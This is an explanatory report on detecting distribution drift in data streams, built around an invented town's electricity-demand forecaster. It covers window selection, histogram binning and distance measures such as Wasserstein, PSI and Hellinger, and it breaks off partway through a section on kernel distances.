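# Distribution shift in streaming data: how to detect it and decide which past data still count

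## What drift is and what has to be decided

A data stream is a sequence of observations that a system has to use as they arrive, such as card payments or readings from sensors and electricity meters. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that data follow the same probability distribution in training, testing and use (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*). *Drift* is any change in that distribution over time. Today's observations will always differ somewhat from yesterday's, but that alone is not drift. *Dealing with Change*, a chapter from the handbook to the stream-learning program MOA, applies the idea only to changes in statistical properties that are larger than chance would explain.

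Drift can make a well-built model fail badly. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes this happening to the models that France's main electricity provider used to forecast demand from the calendar and the weather. Their average error was usually about 1%. The models had learned how people in France use electricity on normal working days, and the 2020 lockdown changed that. In its first weeks, the error rose to about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

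### A town's electricity demand

The running example is an invented town whose utility uses a forecaster to predict hourly electricity demand from temperature. The input X is the temperature in an hour, and the outcome Y is the demand in that hour, in megawatts (MW). Every hour, the forecaster predicts demand for each of the next 24 hours, using a weather forecast that we assume, for simplicity, is always right.

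The joint distribution of temperature and demand splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each temperature occurs. P(Y|X) describes which demands occur at a given temperature, and how often. The forecaster has to learn the second factor, or at least its average. Suppose that in the training period 25% of hours were cold (below 10°C), 55% mild and 20% hot (above 22°C), and that demand averaged 60, 40 and 50 MW in the three bands. Average demand over the year was then 0.25 × 60 + 0.55 × 40 + 0.20 × 50 = 47 MW. Here is what two different changes do to these figures:

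| | Share of hours (cold / mild / hot) | Average demand in MW (cold / mild / hot) | Year's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 25% / 55% / 20% | 60 / 40 / 50 | 47 MW |
| A hot summer | 25% / 45% / 30% | 60 / 40 / 50 | 48 MW |
| Heat pumps | 25% / 55% / 20% | 64 / 40 / 50 | 48 MW |

The hot summer is an example of *covariate drift*, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The heat pumps cause *concept drift*, a change in P(Y|X). Two thousand homes have replaced gas boilers with electric heat pumps that each draw 2 kW in an average cold hour, so demand at the same temperature is now 4 MW higher. The forecaster still predicts 60 MW, so its forecasts are too low all winter. A test on the inputs alone would miss the change because the temperatures look ordinary.

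The example is simplified but realistic. Energy Systems Catapult's *Heat pumps and household energy use on the coldest days* compares two Thursdays a week apart in Great Britain, one averaging 8.7°C and the other 0.5°C. The daily pattern of electricity use hardly changed in gas-heated homes, but in homes with heat pumps, electricity use followed the weather closely. P(Y|X) can also shift toward lower demand. During the energy crisis, from October 2022 to March 2023, French demand was about 11% lower than expected for the temperature and season, based on earlier years, according to *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025).

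The last column of the table shows a change in the outcome's distribution, P(Y), which some authors call label shift or prior-probability shift. Both changes raise average demand by 1 MW, so the utility cannot tell from the average which has happened. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, note that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does. But P(X) and P(Y|X) can change without changing P(Y), because their effects can cancel. If the hot summer came in a year when households cut their cold-hour demand to 56 MW, the average would be back at 47 MW even though both P(X) and P(Y|X) had changed.

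Which factor changes also depends on what the utility records. If the forecaster had also received the number of heat pumps as an input, their spread would count as covariate drift, because demand given temperature *and* heat pumps would be the same as before. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) calls a change in such an unrecorded variable latent drift, and shows how it can alter the observed relation between input and outcome while the mechanism that produces the outcome stays fixed. Concept drift therefore depends on which inputs are recorded as well as on what changes in the world, and recording one more variable sometimes removes it.

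### One term, two senses

Authors use "concept drift" in a broad and a narrow sense. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, apply it to any change in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, as do Webb and colleagues. Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning*, use it only when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and call a change in the inputs "data drift". From here on, "concept drift" has the narrow sense, and "drift" alone means any change in P(X,Y). A *concept*, however, is a stretch of the stream in which P(X,Y) stays the same, or that distribution itself.

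The literature also calls covariate drift "covariate shift" or "virtual drift", and concept drift "real drift". *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists other names for concept drift, including "conditional shift" and "population drift". Usage can be inconsistent even within a single paper, so it is safer to go by the formula than by the name. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives holiday spending as an example of real drift in card-fraud detection and fraudsters' new tactics as an example of virtual drift. By the paper's own formulas, the reverse seems more natural, since holidays change what transactions look like and new tactics change which transactions are fraudulent.

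### How a change unfolds

Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a drift as w = d_e − d_s, where the drift starts at observation d_s and is complete at observation d_e.

In *abrupt* drift, the transition takes little or no time. The French lockdown is a good example, though even that change was not instantaneous. The order took effect at midday on 17 March 2020, but Obst and colleagues start their lockdown period on the 16th because behaviour had already changed, and they describe consumers as settling down only in the second month. Webb and colleagues allow for such transitions by letting the user choose the longest one that still counts as abrupt.

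In *gradual* drift the old and the new concept alternate, and the new one turns up more and more often. Suppose a factory in the town tries out a night shift, first on one night a week, then on three, finally on all of them. At time t the distribution is a mixture,

P_t = (1 − f_t) P_old + f_t P_new,

where f_t, the probability that the new concept is in force, climbs from 0 to 1. (Webb and colleagues call this probabilistic drift, and use "gradual" for any transition made of small steps.) In *incremental* drift the concept itself moves through intermediate states, as when the heat pumps go in house by house and every cold hour brings slightly more demand than it would have a month earlier.

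Averages do not distinguish a gradual change from an incremental one. Suppose the night shift raises demand from 20 to 26 MW. Halfway through a gradual change, demand is near 20 MW on half the nights and near 26 MW on the other half, while halfway through an incremental change it is near 23 MW every night. The mean is 23 MW in both cases, and only the shape of the distribution differs.

*Recurring* drift brings back an earlier concept. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of public transport, which people use differently during the working week and at weekends. The recurrence may or may not follow a fixed schedule. Webb and colleagues observe that winter comes every year, but its start and length vary.

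### Why covariate drift can still hurt

A hot summer can make a forecaster less accurate even if it leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, because real models learn the relation well only at temperatures where they had plenty of data. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) suggests that drift in the inputs alone may not require handling. That is right for a model that has learned the correct relation at every temperature.

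Suppose the forecaster fitted a straight line to the town's hot hours, nearly all of them between 22°C and 30°C, where demand climbs from 44 to 52 MW, or 1 MW per degree. Above 30°C the true slope is 2 MW per degree because air conditioners work harder. At 36°C the line predicts 58 MW, but the town uses 64. Such hours made up 1% of the training period, so an error of 6 MW there added only 0.06 MW to the average error, too little to affect the fitted line much. If these hours become 10% of the total, the same error adds 0.6 MW, even though neither the model nor the relation between temperature and demand has changed.

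*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) calls this case "zoom-in" drift, where the inputs concentrate in a region that the model had seen only sparsely. In "expansionary" drift, the inputs enter a region it had never seen, as in the town's first hour at 42°C. The model needs updating in both cases, and the old data remain true.

The same curvature can make covariate drift look like concept drift. Argus Media (2026), an energy-market news service, fitted a straight line to German weekday power demand against maximum temperatures in Essen and found that demand rose more per extra degree in summer 2026 than in 2023–25. The slope alone doesn't show whether this was due to more air conditioning or more very hot days. If the true relation bends upward, more very hot days would steepen the line because more of the data would come from the steep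 part of the curve.

### Dependence, seasons and late outcomes

Much of the theory of streams treats observations as independent draws, an assumption that MOA calls dubious or "patently false" in many situations. A hot hour usually follows another hot hour. A week of the town's data holds 168 readings but perhaps only two or three spells of weather, so a test that treats the readings as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of its result.

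Researchers disagree about whether seasonal change is drift. Hinder and colleagues give seasons as a reason to expect recurring drift. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, treat seasonal change as part of the concept, because they consider drift unforeseeable and every summer is hotter than the winter before it. The answer depends largely on the model's training data. If a forecaster is trained on whole years, with the date among its inputs, its training data already cover July, but if it is trained only on the last four weeks, July brings a different distribution each year. This report treats seasons as recurring concepts, but a detector that compares July with January will raise a needless alarm every year.

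*Label delay* is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome. Test-then-train evaluation, the standard way to score a stream learner, tests the model on each observation and then trains it on the same one. As Cossu and colleagues describe it, the true outcome arrives before the next input. But when a forecaster predicts H steps ahead, its newest example with a complete outcome at time t is (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}) (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Unmix Drift*). If a factory in the town closes at noon on Tuesday, the utility has to wait until noon on Wednesday to fully score the first forecast made after the closure.

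Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, tried to measure how much this wait increases forecast error. They ran three forecasting models on five real datasets, with horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps, and updated each model at every step. One version of each model learned from the newest example available in practice. The other learned from the example one step back, as if its outcome were already known. Squared error was on average 107% higher in the first version, but the increase varied widely. On the electricity data, it was 1–3% for PatchTST and around 400% for OneNet.

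Zhao and Shen interpret the gap as a sign of drift during the wait, but their design probably exaggerates it. The outcome one step back contains all but one of the H values that the model is about to predict, so the idealised version is given most of the answers. A cleaner test is to vary how long outcomes are held back. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested delays from one step up to twice the forecast horizon. Accuracy still fell as the delay grew, even though the current inputs were available immediately.

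### What to do with the past

Once the distribution has changed, or seems to have, whoever runs the model has four broad choices.

The first is to keep all the data and continue learning. This suits the hot summer, since every old observation still describes the town correctly and the new ones fill in the region where data was sparse. It works badly after the heat pumps are installed. With 900 old cold hours averaging 60 MW and 100 new ones averaging 64 MW, the pooled average is 60.4 MW, so forecasts for cold hours are still 3.6 MW too low.

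Training the model only on a recent look-back window removes most of that error. However, the estimate is noisier because it uses fewer observations, and the window also drops older data from mild and hot hours that is still valid.

A *reset* goes further, discarding what the model learned and starting again from new data. Webb and colleagues suggest refining the existing model after a small abrupt drift and perhaps abandoning it after a large one. Cossu and colleagues see forgetting as desirable only where the new concept contradicts the old one rather than extending it. A record heatwave might be large enough to justify a reset by the first criterion, but not by the second, because it contradicts nothing the model learned. Timing also matters, because a forecaster reset in April will reach its first cold week in November without having been trained on winter data.

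The last choice is to bring back stored data or a model trained on them. For recurring drift, Lu and colleagues describe the task as finding the best-matching historical concept in the shortest time. The utility might save its winter model in spring and restore it in November, so that it doesn't have to train a new one every year. But if the heat pumps were installed over the summer, the restored model will be 4 MW short in the average cold hour, even though the new winter's temperatures closely match the old one's.

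## Choosing the windows and histograms to compare

Many drift detectors compare two batches of data, a *reference window* of past observations and a *current window* of recent ones. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2022) divides this process into four stages: selecting the data for the two windows, summarising each window, computing a difference between the summaries, and deciding whether it is large enough to report. In the town, a detector might take last week's and this week's temperatures, count the hours in each temperature band, add up the absolute differences between the counts, and raise an alarm if the total passes a limit.

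The first two stages matter more than the formula used in the third. Hinder and colleagues varied each part of the process on seven datasets and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. The type of summary affected detection most, followed by the dataset. Window length and the position of the cut between the windows had a moderate effect, and the formula for the difference had hardly any.

### Fixed and sliding references

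A *fixed* reference never changes. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019), a paper on finding anomalies in streams, uses the observations from an initial probationary period as its fixed reference. A *sliding* reference moves forward with the current window, so the detector compares the present with the immediate past.

A detector with a sliding reference easily misses slow drift. Suppose the town's heat pumps are installed over 40 weeks and raise average demand in cold hours by 4 MW. If the detector compares each week with the previous one, the difference is only 0.1 MW. With a fixed reference from before the first installation, the difference grows to 4 MW. After an abrupt change, two adjacent one-week windows differ most one week after the change and stop differing after two weeks, when both contain only new data. A comparison with the fixed reference continues to show the difference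 until someone replaces the reference.

The drawback of a fixed reference is that comparing new data with it also detects seasonal changes. The utility can reduce this problem by keeping a separate reference for each season. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce, uses both designs and finds that the fixed one takes much less computation.

A reference can also grow to include all data since a chosen starting point. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* calls this a landmark window, but *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) uses the same term for a window that ends at a chosen event. A growing reference becomes steadily less noisy, but after a drift, its old data outnumber the new for a long time.

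*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) lets the user set a window's length as a number of observations or a period of time. If an hourly meter never fails, 168 readings always cover one week. If the meter loses all of Wednesday, a window of 168 readings ending on Sunday night reaches back to the previous Sunday, so it contains two Sundays and no Wednesday. A one-week window doesn't repeat a day, but it has only 144 readings. The town's demand depends on the day of the week, so time is usually the better choice, and the windows should cover whole weeks. A five-day window sometimes includes a weekend and sometimes doesn't, so its contents change even without drift.

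### How long the windows should be

Shorter windows react faster but give noisier estimates. Suppose the town's hourly demand has a standard deviation of 8 MW and, for now, that the hours are independent. The difference between the averages of two n-hour windows then has a standard error of 8√(2/n) MW, which is 2.3 MW for one-day windows and 0.9 MW for one-week windows.

If a factory closes and demand falls by 3 MW, the drop is only 1.3 standard errors with one-day windows, so it could easily be chance. With one-week windows it is 3.4 standard errors, but only once the current window has filled with new data. One day after the closure, six of that window's seven days are from before it, so the averages differ by only 0.4 MW. A 12 MW drop would reach 5 standard errors within a day with one-day windows, but only about 2 with one-week windows. These standard errors assume that the hours are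 independent, which real hours are not, so the true uncertainty is larger in every case.

*A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which small windows can lead to false alarms and large ones to missed drifts. Khan and Sadaoui add that small windows suit sudden drift but may fail to capture gradual drift. In *Fading Histograms in Detecting Distribution and Concept Changes*, Sebastião, Gama and Mendonça measured the effect of the reference's length on 180 artificial changes. Doubling it at the same alarm threshold raised the share of correct alarms from 87% to 98%, but lowered the share of changes detected from 100% to 97% and slowed detection.

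### The Window Dilemma

A more basic objection, which Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl make in *The Window Dilemma*, is that the drift a detector reports depends on how the data were selected and divided, and may not match what happened in the stream.

In their example, the observations come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises steadily from 0 at time 0 to 10 at time 100. The aim is to compare the distributions at the two ends, whose means are 10 apart and which barely overlap. The detector can only cut the window at some time k and compare the two parts. Their averages are roughly

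k/20 and (100 + k)/20.

A cut in the middle gives averages of 2.5 and 7.5. The gap of 5 is half the true change, and the two distributions now share about 16% of their area. Moving the cut to time 90 raises the later average to 9.5, close to the final mean, but it also raises the earlier average to 4.5, far from the initial mean of 0. The gap is 5 wherever the cut falls.

The authors conclude that drift detection is ill-posed. An alarm shows at most that two selected batches look different, and on a real stream there is usually no record of when the distribution changed, so nobody can check whether the alarm was right. Researchers therefore rely on synthetic data or on real data into which they have inserted a change. Better predictions after an alarm don't settle the matter either, because retraining on recent data can help even when the alarm was false. (The paper also reports that simple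 retraining often did better than drift detectors.)

The example supports a narrower conclusion. The two halves badly underestimate the size of the change, but they leave no doubt that it occurred. With one observation per time step, each half has about 50 observations, and a gap of 5 is about 14 standard errors. The authors accept that a method might detect the change, but question whether that is useful. An alarm could give the utility a good reason to investigate, although it would be a poor basis for deciding how many megawatts to add to the forecast.

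A badly placed cut can also hide a change completely. Suppose a factory runs a night shift only in the second and third weeks of a four-week window. A cut in the middle puts one week with the shift and one without it in each half, so the halves match. A cut after the first week would reveal the difference. Hinder and colleagues cite a proof that if there is drift, at least one cut separates two stretches with different distributions. A detector can therefore try several cuts, but each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm.

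In their later survey, Hinder and colleagues tested three methods and found that all of them did significantly better when the drift fell exactly at the cut than when it fell at a random point in the sample. How precisely a detector can locate the drift depends on the data. In their 2022 experiments, they used samples of 150 observations and checked whether the measured difference was larger at the true change point than at a cut 3% of the sample away. On electricity-market data, it was larger in 80–100% of runs, depending on the method. On SEA, a synthetic stream, it was larger in at most 52% of runs for any method, about what guessing would achieve.

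The objection about verification is harder to answer, but how much it matters depends on the setting. The utility can look up when a factory closed or how many heat pumps were installed, but many stream operators can't make such checks. More fundamentally, a distribution can't be identified from a single observation, so every detector has to assume that neighbouring observations come from nearly the same distribution. A concept that lasts for only a few readings may therefore be undetectable.

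### How to divide the values into bins

The second stage reduces each window to a summary, often a *histogram*, which divides the possible values into bins and gives the share of the window's readings in each bin. The town's shares of cold, mild and hot hours form a histogram with three bins. Both windows must use the same bins, or the shares are not comparable.

*Equal-width bins* are the simplest. Sebastião and colleagues chose them because they are easy to set up, update and read. For values with a range R and a tolerated mean squared error ε, they use at least R/(2√ε) bins. Each bin is then at most 2√ε wide, so replacing every reading with the midpoint of its bin moves it by no more than √ε and keeps the mean squared error within ε. If temperatures span 40°C and an error of 1°C is acceptable, the rule gives 20 bins, each 2°C wide. The rule doesn't account for how many readings are available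 to fill the bins.

*Equal-count bins* each hold the same number of reference readings, so they are narrow where data are plentiful and wide where data are sparse. This avoids bins that are nearly empty from the start, but it can hide changes at the extremes. With five equal-count bins, the town's top bin would cover everything above 22°C. If many hours moved from 25°C to 36°C, the histogram would stay the same, even though the forecasts are 6 MW too low at 36°C.

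Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning*, call such a bin an *offset partition*. Readings become more common in one part of the bin and less common in another, and the two changes cancel at least partly. If p and q are the old and new densities and S is the bin, the condition is

∫_S |p − q| dx > |∫_S p dx − ∫_S q dx|.

Smaller and more compact bins reduce the risk. They can't remove it, because nobody knows in advance which way the data will move.

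A regular grid soon becomes impractical with several inputs. Ten bins each for temperature, humidity and wind speed make 1,000 combinations, but a week has only 168 readings. A separate histogram for each input avoids this problem but misses changes in how the inputs vary together. Hinder and colleagues tested both separate histograms and bins that used all the variables together on a synthetic stream called the rotating hyperplane, comparing each sample containing drift with a shuffled copy of itself, which has none. Separate histograms gave a larger difference for the real sample than for the shuffled copy in only 48% of runs. The joint bins, built by splitting the data at random, did so in essentially every run.

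*Tree bins* come from splitting the data repeatedly, one variable at a time. QuantTree, for example, chooses the splits so that all bins hold about the same share of the reference data. *Cluster bins* come from grouping nearby observations, and each new observation goes into the closest group. Liu and colleagues prefer clusters because a tree's rectangular bins can stretch across the gap between two groups, which makes offset partitions more likely.

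The choice of bins can affect how reliably drift is detected. On weather data from Nebraska, Hinder and colleagues trained decision trees to predict when each reading had arrived, and used the branches as bins. This method picked out the sample with drift in 99% of runs, compared with 80–91% for the other methods. The researchers had tuned every method's settings for the best results, so all these figures are probably higher than an operator would see.

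### Too few bins and too many

A histogram with too few bins can hide real changes. If temperatures stay between 11°C and 16°C one week and between 16°C and 21°C another, all 168 hourly readings from each week fall in the town's mild band, even though the second week is 5°C warmer. With too many bins, the histograms differ by chance. The table shows what to expect from two weeks with no drift if every reading is independent and equally likely to fall in any bin. The last column gives the share of one week's readings that would have to change bins for the two histograms to match.

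| Number of bins | Average readings per bin | Mismatch due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 6% |
| 12 | 14 | 14% |
| 84 | 2 | 38% |

With 84 bins, about 11 would be empty each week. Real readings are not independent, so the mismatch between two actual weeks would be larger than the values in the table.

Published advice on binning varies widely. Liu and colleagues require at least 50 reference observations in each bin and at least 5 expected in the current window, so that a chi-square test, a standard test for comparing counts, is reliable. A one-week reference would then allow only three bins. In *Concept Drift Detection in Histogram-Based Straightforward Data Stream Prediction*, Casillas, Wang and Yao used 20 bins and found that their detector needed at least 10 to be sensitive enough. They used synthetic streams and a different kind of test, so their figure isn't a general rule. A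 utility that wants both fine bins and a reliable chi-square test needs a reference much longer than a week.

### Values outside the bins and missing readings

Equal-width bins need a minimum and a maximum, and drift may push values past them. Suppose the town's last bin runs from 32°C to 36°C and held 5% of the reference hours. In a heatwave, 8 of the week's 168 hours fall in that bin and 17 are hotter still. If the program drops those 17 hours, the last bin holds 8 of the remaining 151, or 5%, and the upper end looks normal. If it counts them in the last bin, the share rises to 15%. A separate open-ended bin for everything above 36°C is better, though neither option distinguishes 37°C from 45°C.

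Missing readings can have the opposite effect and create a difference where there is none. If the meter fails for a day and the utility fills the gap with the week's average, 24 identical values, or 14% of the week's readings, go into one bin. In *Concept Drift Detection*, a separate paper on missing values, Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020) instead count an incomplete observation partly in each bin it might belong to.

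### Fading histograms

A window treats an observation as fully relevant until it drops out, and then ignores it. A *fading histogram* reduces the weight of old observations gradually. When a new one arrives, the program multiplies every bin's count by a fading factor α, slightly below 1, and then adds 1 to the bin that contains the new value. After i observations, the share of bin j is

F_j(i) = Σ α^(i−l) C_j(l) / Σ α^(i−l),

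where both sums run over l = 1, …, i, and C_j(l) is 1 if observation l fell in bin j and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't need to store the observations themselves.

Sebastião and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 artificial values whose mean jumps from 5 to 10 after the first 2,500. They set α to 0.997, which halves an observation's weight about every 230 steps. By the formula, values from before the jump make up 22% of the fading histogram at observation 3,000, compared with 83% of an ordinary histogram of the stream so far. At observation 4,000, the shares are 1% and 63%.

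Choosing a fading factor involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a window. Casillas and colleagues calculate the factor α from a memory length δ, as α = (δ − 1)/δ. A memory of 168 hours gives α = 0.994, so a week-old reading has 37% of the weight of a new one. Sebastião and colleagues tested several factors on artificial streams whose mean changed once. The table gives their results for streams that were stable for 1,000 or 5,000 observations before the change, with 270 streams for each length.

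| Fading factor | Stable for 1,000: average delay / missed changes / false alarms | Stable for 5,000: average delay / missed changes / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | 249 / 14 / 7 | 365 / 35 / 7 |
| 0.999 | 219 / 5 / 10 | 228 / 11 / 34 |
| 0.997 | 176 / 0 / 34 | 187 / 0 / 182 |

Without fading, a longer stable period made the change harder to detect, because the current window kept growing and its old values diluted the new ones. Strong fading prevented this but caused many more false alarms. The number of false alarms rose from 34 to 182, roughly in proportion to a stable period five times as long, so a setting that looks acceptable in a short trial could raise many false alarms over a year.

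### What a histogram leaves out

A histogram discards the order of the readings, so the temperatures 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 produce the same histogram as 14, 13, 12, 11, 10. But order often carries information. Read and Žliobaitė point to obvious dependence between successive values in the Electricity dataset, a common benchmark for stream learning. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer argue in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) that the usual definitions of drift need major changes when observations depend on each other.

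One remedy is a histogram of the differences between successive readings. The rising series gives +1 four times, and its reversal gives −1 four times. But this histogram discards the order of the differences and the level of the series. The series 10, 11, 12, 11, 10 and 10, 11, 10, 11, 10 each contain two steps up and two steps down, so they have the same histogram of differences.

A histogram of *lagged pairs*, which counts each reading together with the one before it, separates them because only the first series contains the pair (11, 12). However, it needs many bins. With twelve bins for each reading, there are 144 combinations for the 167 pairs in a week. Four bins for each reading is more realistic, since it gives about ten pairs per combination.

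Neither remedy detects a pattern that has moved to a different time of day. Suppose a factory adds 6 MW to a steady demand of 40 MW for 12 hours every day, then switches from day shifts to night shifts. Demand is still 46 MW for half the hours and 40 MW for the rest, with one step up and one step down a day. The histograms of demand, differences and lagged pairs therefore stay essentially the same.

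A histogram of forecast errors (actual demand minus forecast) would reveal the switch. If the forecaster also used the time of day and had learned the old pattern, its errors would go from about zero to −6 MW by day and +6 MW at night. The utility gets these errors late because of label delay. It also needs a new reference window whenever it retrains the forecaster, because a different model makes different errors even if the town hasn't changed.

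## Measuring the distance between two histograms

Histograms from two different weeks almost never match exactly, so a detector needs to measure how far apart they are. How large that distance must be to justify an alarm is a separate question. Some formulas depend only on how many readings changed bins, while others also depend on how far they moved.

### The cost of moving mass

The *Wasserstein distance* takes both into account. Faber, Corizzo and colleagues (2022), in *WATCH*, explain it by treating a distribution as a pile of earth. The work of turning one pile into another is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed. Computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance.

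For two histograms, let p_i be the share of the reference window in bin i, q_j the share of the current window in bin j, and d(i,j) the distance between the centres of the two bins. A transport plan specifies the share γ(i,j) to move from bin i to bin j. Anderson and Keehan (2025), in *Nonstationary Distribution Estimation via Wasserstein Probability Flows*, use the standard formulation as a linear program:

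W = min Σ_i Σ_j d(i,j) γ(i,j), subject to Σ_j γ(i,j) = p_i and Σ_i γ(i,j) = q_j.

The two conditions ensure that the plan uses up the old histogram and produces exactly the new one. Because the shares add up to 1, W is an average distance per reading, in the units of the variable, which are degrees for the town's temperatures.

With one variable and bins of equal width h, there is no need to search for the best plan. Let F_k and G_k be the cumulative shares of the two windows, meaning the share of readings in bin k and all the bins below it. If F_k is 0.4 and G_k is 0.1, a share of 0.3 has to cross the upper boundary of bin k, and each crossing covers one bin width. Adding up the crossings gives

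W = h Σ_k |F_k − G_k|.

Suppose the town's temperature bins are 10°C wide and centred on 5, 15, 25 and 35°C, and that the hours have become much warmer:

| Bin centre | 5°C | 15°C | 25°C | 35°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference share | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Current share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reference cumulative share | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Current cumulative share | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
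| Absolute difference | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.0, so the distance is 10 × 1.0 = 10°C. One plan that achieves this distance moves a share of 0.3 from the 5°C bin to the 35°C bin, which contributes 0.3 × 30 = 9°C, and a share of 0.1 from the 15°C bin to the 25°C bin, which contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1°C.

The average temperature has also risen by 10°C, from 15°C to 25°C. This rise equals the Wasserstein distance because no reading had to move down. The two differ when readings have to move in both directions. For example, if the shares change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, the average stays at 20°C, but the Wasserstein distance is 4°C because the temperatures have spread out.

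The calculation doesn't need a histogram. Gentile, Huang and Murphy (2026) point out in *Wasserstein-Based Identification of Metastable States in Time Series Data* that for a single variable it comes down to sorting two lists. If one window contains 8, 12, 15 and 21°C and the other 10, 13, 20 and 25°C, pairing them in order gives gaps of 2, 1, 5 and 4 degrees, and the distance is their average, 3°C. Sorting avoids the errors that wide bins introduce. For example, the two mild weeks that looked identical in the town's three broad bands are 5°C apart by this method.

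The Wasserstein distance also works well with narrow bins. In the earlier comparison of two drift-free weeks, going from 3 bins to 84 raised the mismatch due to chance from 6% to 38%. If those bins divide a range of 40°C equally, the Wasserstein distance due to chance rises only from about 1.1°C to 1.4°C. Many of the extra mismatches are between neighbouring bins, and moving a reading to the next bin adds little to the distance when the bins are narrow.

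### Measures that use only the shares

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|. It equals the share of readings that would have to change bins for the histograms to match, regardless of how far apart the bins are. For the warmer town, it is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap between the cumulative shares, which here is also 0.4. Detectors usually calculate it from the raw readings. Hinder and colleagues explain in their survey that its distribution in large drift-free samples doesn't depend on the distribution of the data, so it is easy to turn into a statistical test. The statistic depends on the order of the values but not their spacing. It can understate a change in spread. When the town's temperatures moved outwards in both directions, total variation was 0.4 but the largest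 cumulative gap was only 0.2.

The *population stability index* (PSI) is Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i), or about 0.91 in the example. Its logarithm gives extra weight to bins that were nearly empty. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 2% of readings adds 0.057 to the index, while one that grows from 40% to 41.9% adds only 0.0009. The index is therefore useful for noticing values that used to be rare, but two or three readings can have a large effect on it. If a bin is empty in just one of the windows, the index is infinite. Analysts often replace the zero with a small constant, but then the result depends on the constant. When a bin goes from empty to 5%, a constant of 0.001 adds 0.19 to the index and a constant of 0.0001 adds 0.31.

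The *Hellinger distance*, √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²), also gives extra weight to rare values, but it always lies between 0 and 1 and is defined even when some bins are empty. In the example it is 0.33.

To see what these measures leave out, start again from the reference shares and move a share of 0.2 out of the 5°C bin, either to 15°C or to 35°C:

| Change | Wasserstein | Total variation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | PSI | Hellinger |
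|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer town (first example) | 10°C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Move 0.2 from 5°C to 15°C | 2°C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Move 0.2 from 5°C to 35°C | 6°C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Total variation and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic each have the same value for both moves, although one move is three times as long as the other. PSI and the Hellinger distance are higher for the move to 35°C because the 35°C bin held fewer readings to begin with, not because the move is longer. If the two bins had started with each other's shares, the move to 15°C would have produced the higher values.

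### When distance should count

The length of a move matters because demand depends on temperature. Hours that warm from 5°C to 15°C need less heating, while hours that warm to 35°C need air conditioning. The Wasserstein distance also limits how much covariate drift can change average demand. If demand never changes by more than 2 MW per degree, a drift of 1°C in Wasserstein distance can change average demand by at most 2 MW. The actual change may be much smaller because reduced heating can offset extra cooling.

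The Wasserstein distance also helps when the two windows have no values in common, because it keeps growing as the data move further away. Total variation stays at its maximum of 1 whether the new readings are 10 or 30 degrees away from the old ones. Gentile and colleagues note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which PSI sums in both directions, isn't even defined in this case.

The distance between categories can be meaningless. If the utility numbers its tariffs from 1 to 4, a customer who switches from tariff 1 to tariff 4 hasn't moved three times as far as one who switches to tariff 2. Total variation is a better choice for such data. Times of day need a circular distance, since 23:00 and 01:00 are two hours apart, not 22. Gentile and colleagues use a circular distance for the angles between parts of a molecule.

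Anderson and Keehan see the freedom to choose the underlying distance as an advantage of the method. The utility could measure a move between temperatures by the change in predicted demand instead of in degrees. If the forecaster had correctly learned the true slope of 2 MW per degree between 34°C and 36°C, warming across that range would count as 4 MW, while a shift between two mild temperatures might count as almost zero. However, a move between a cool and a hot temperature with the same predicted demand would count as zero, even if the forecaster is much less reliable in the heat.

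*Kernel distances* are a compromise. A kernel k(x,y) scores the similarity of two readings. It often equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The best-known kernel distance, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), combines the average similarity within each window with the average similarity between the two:

MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 × average k(x,y).

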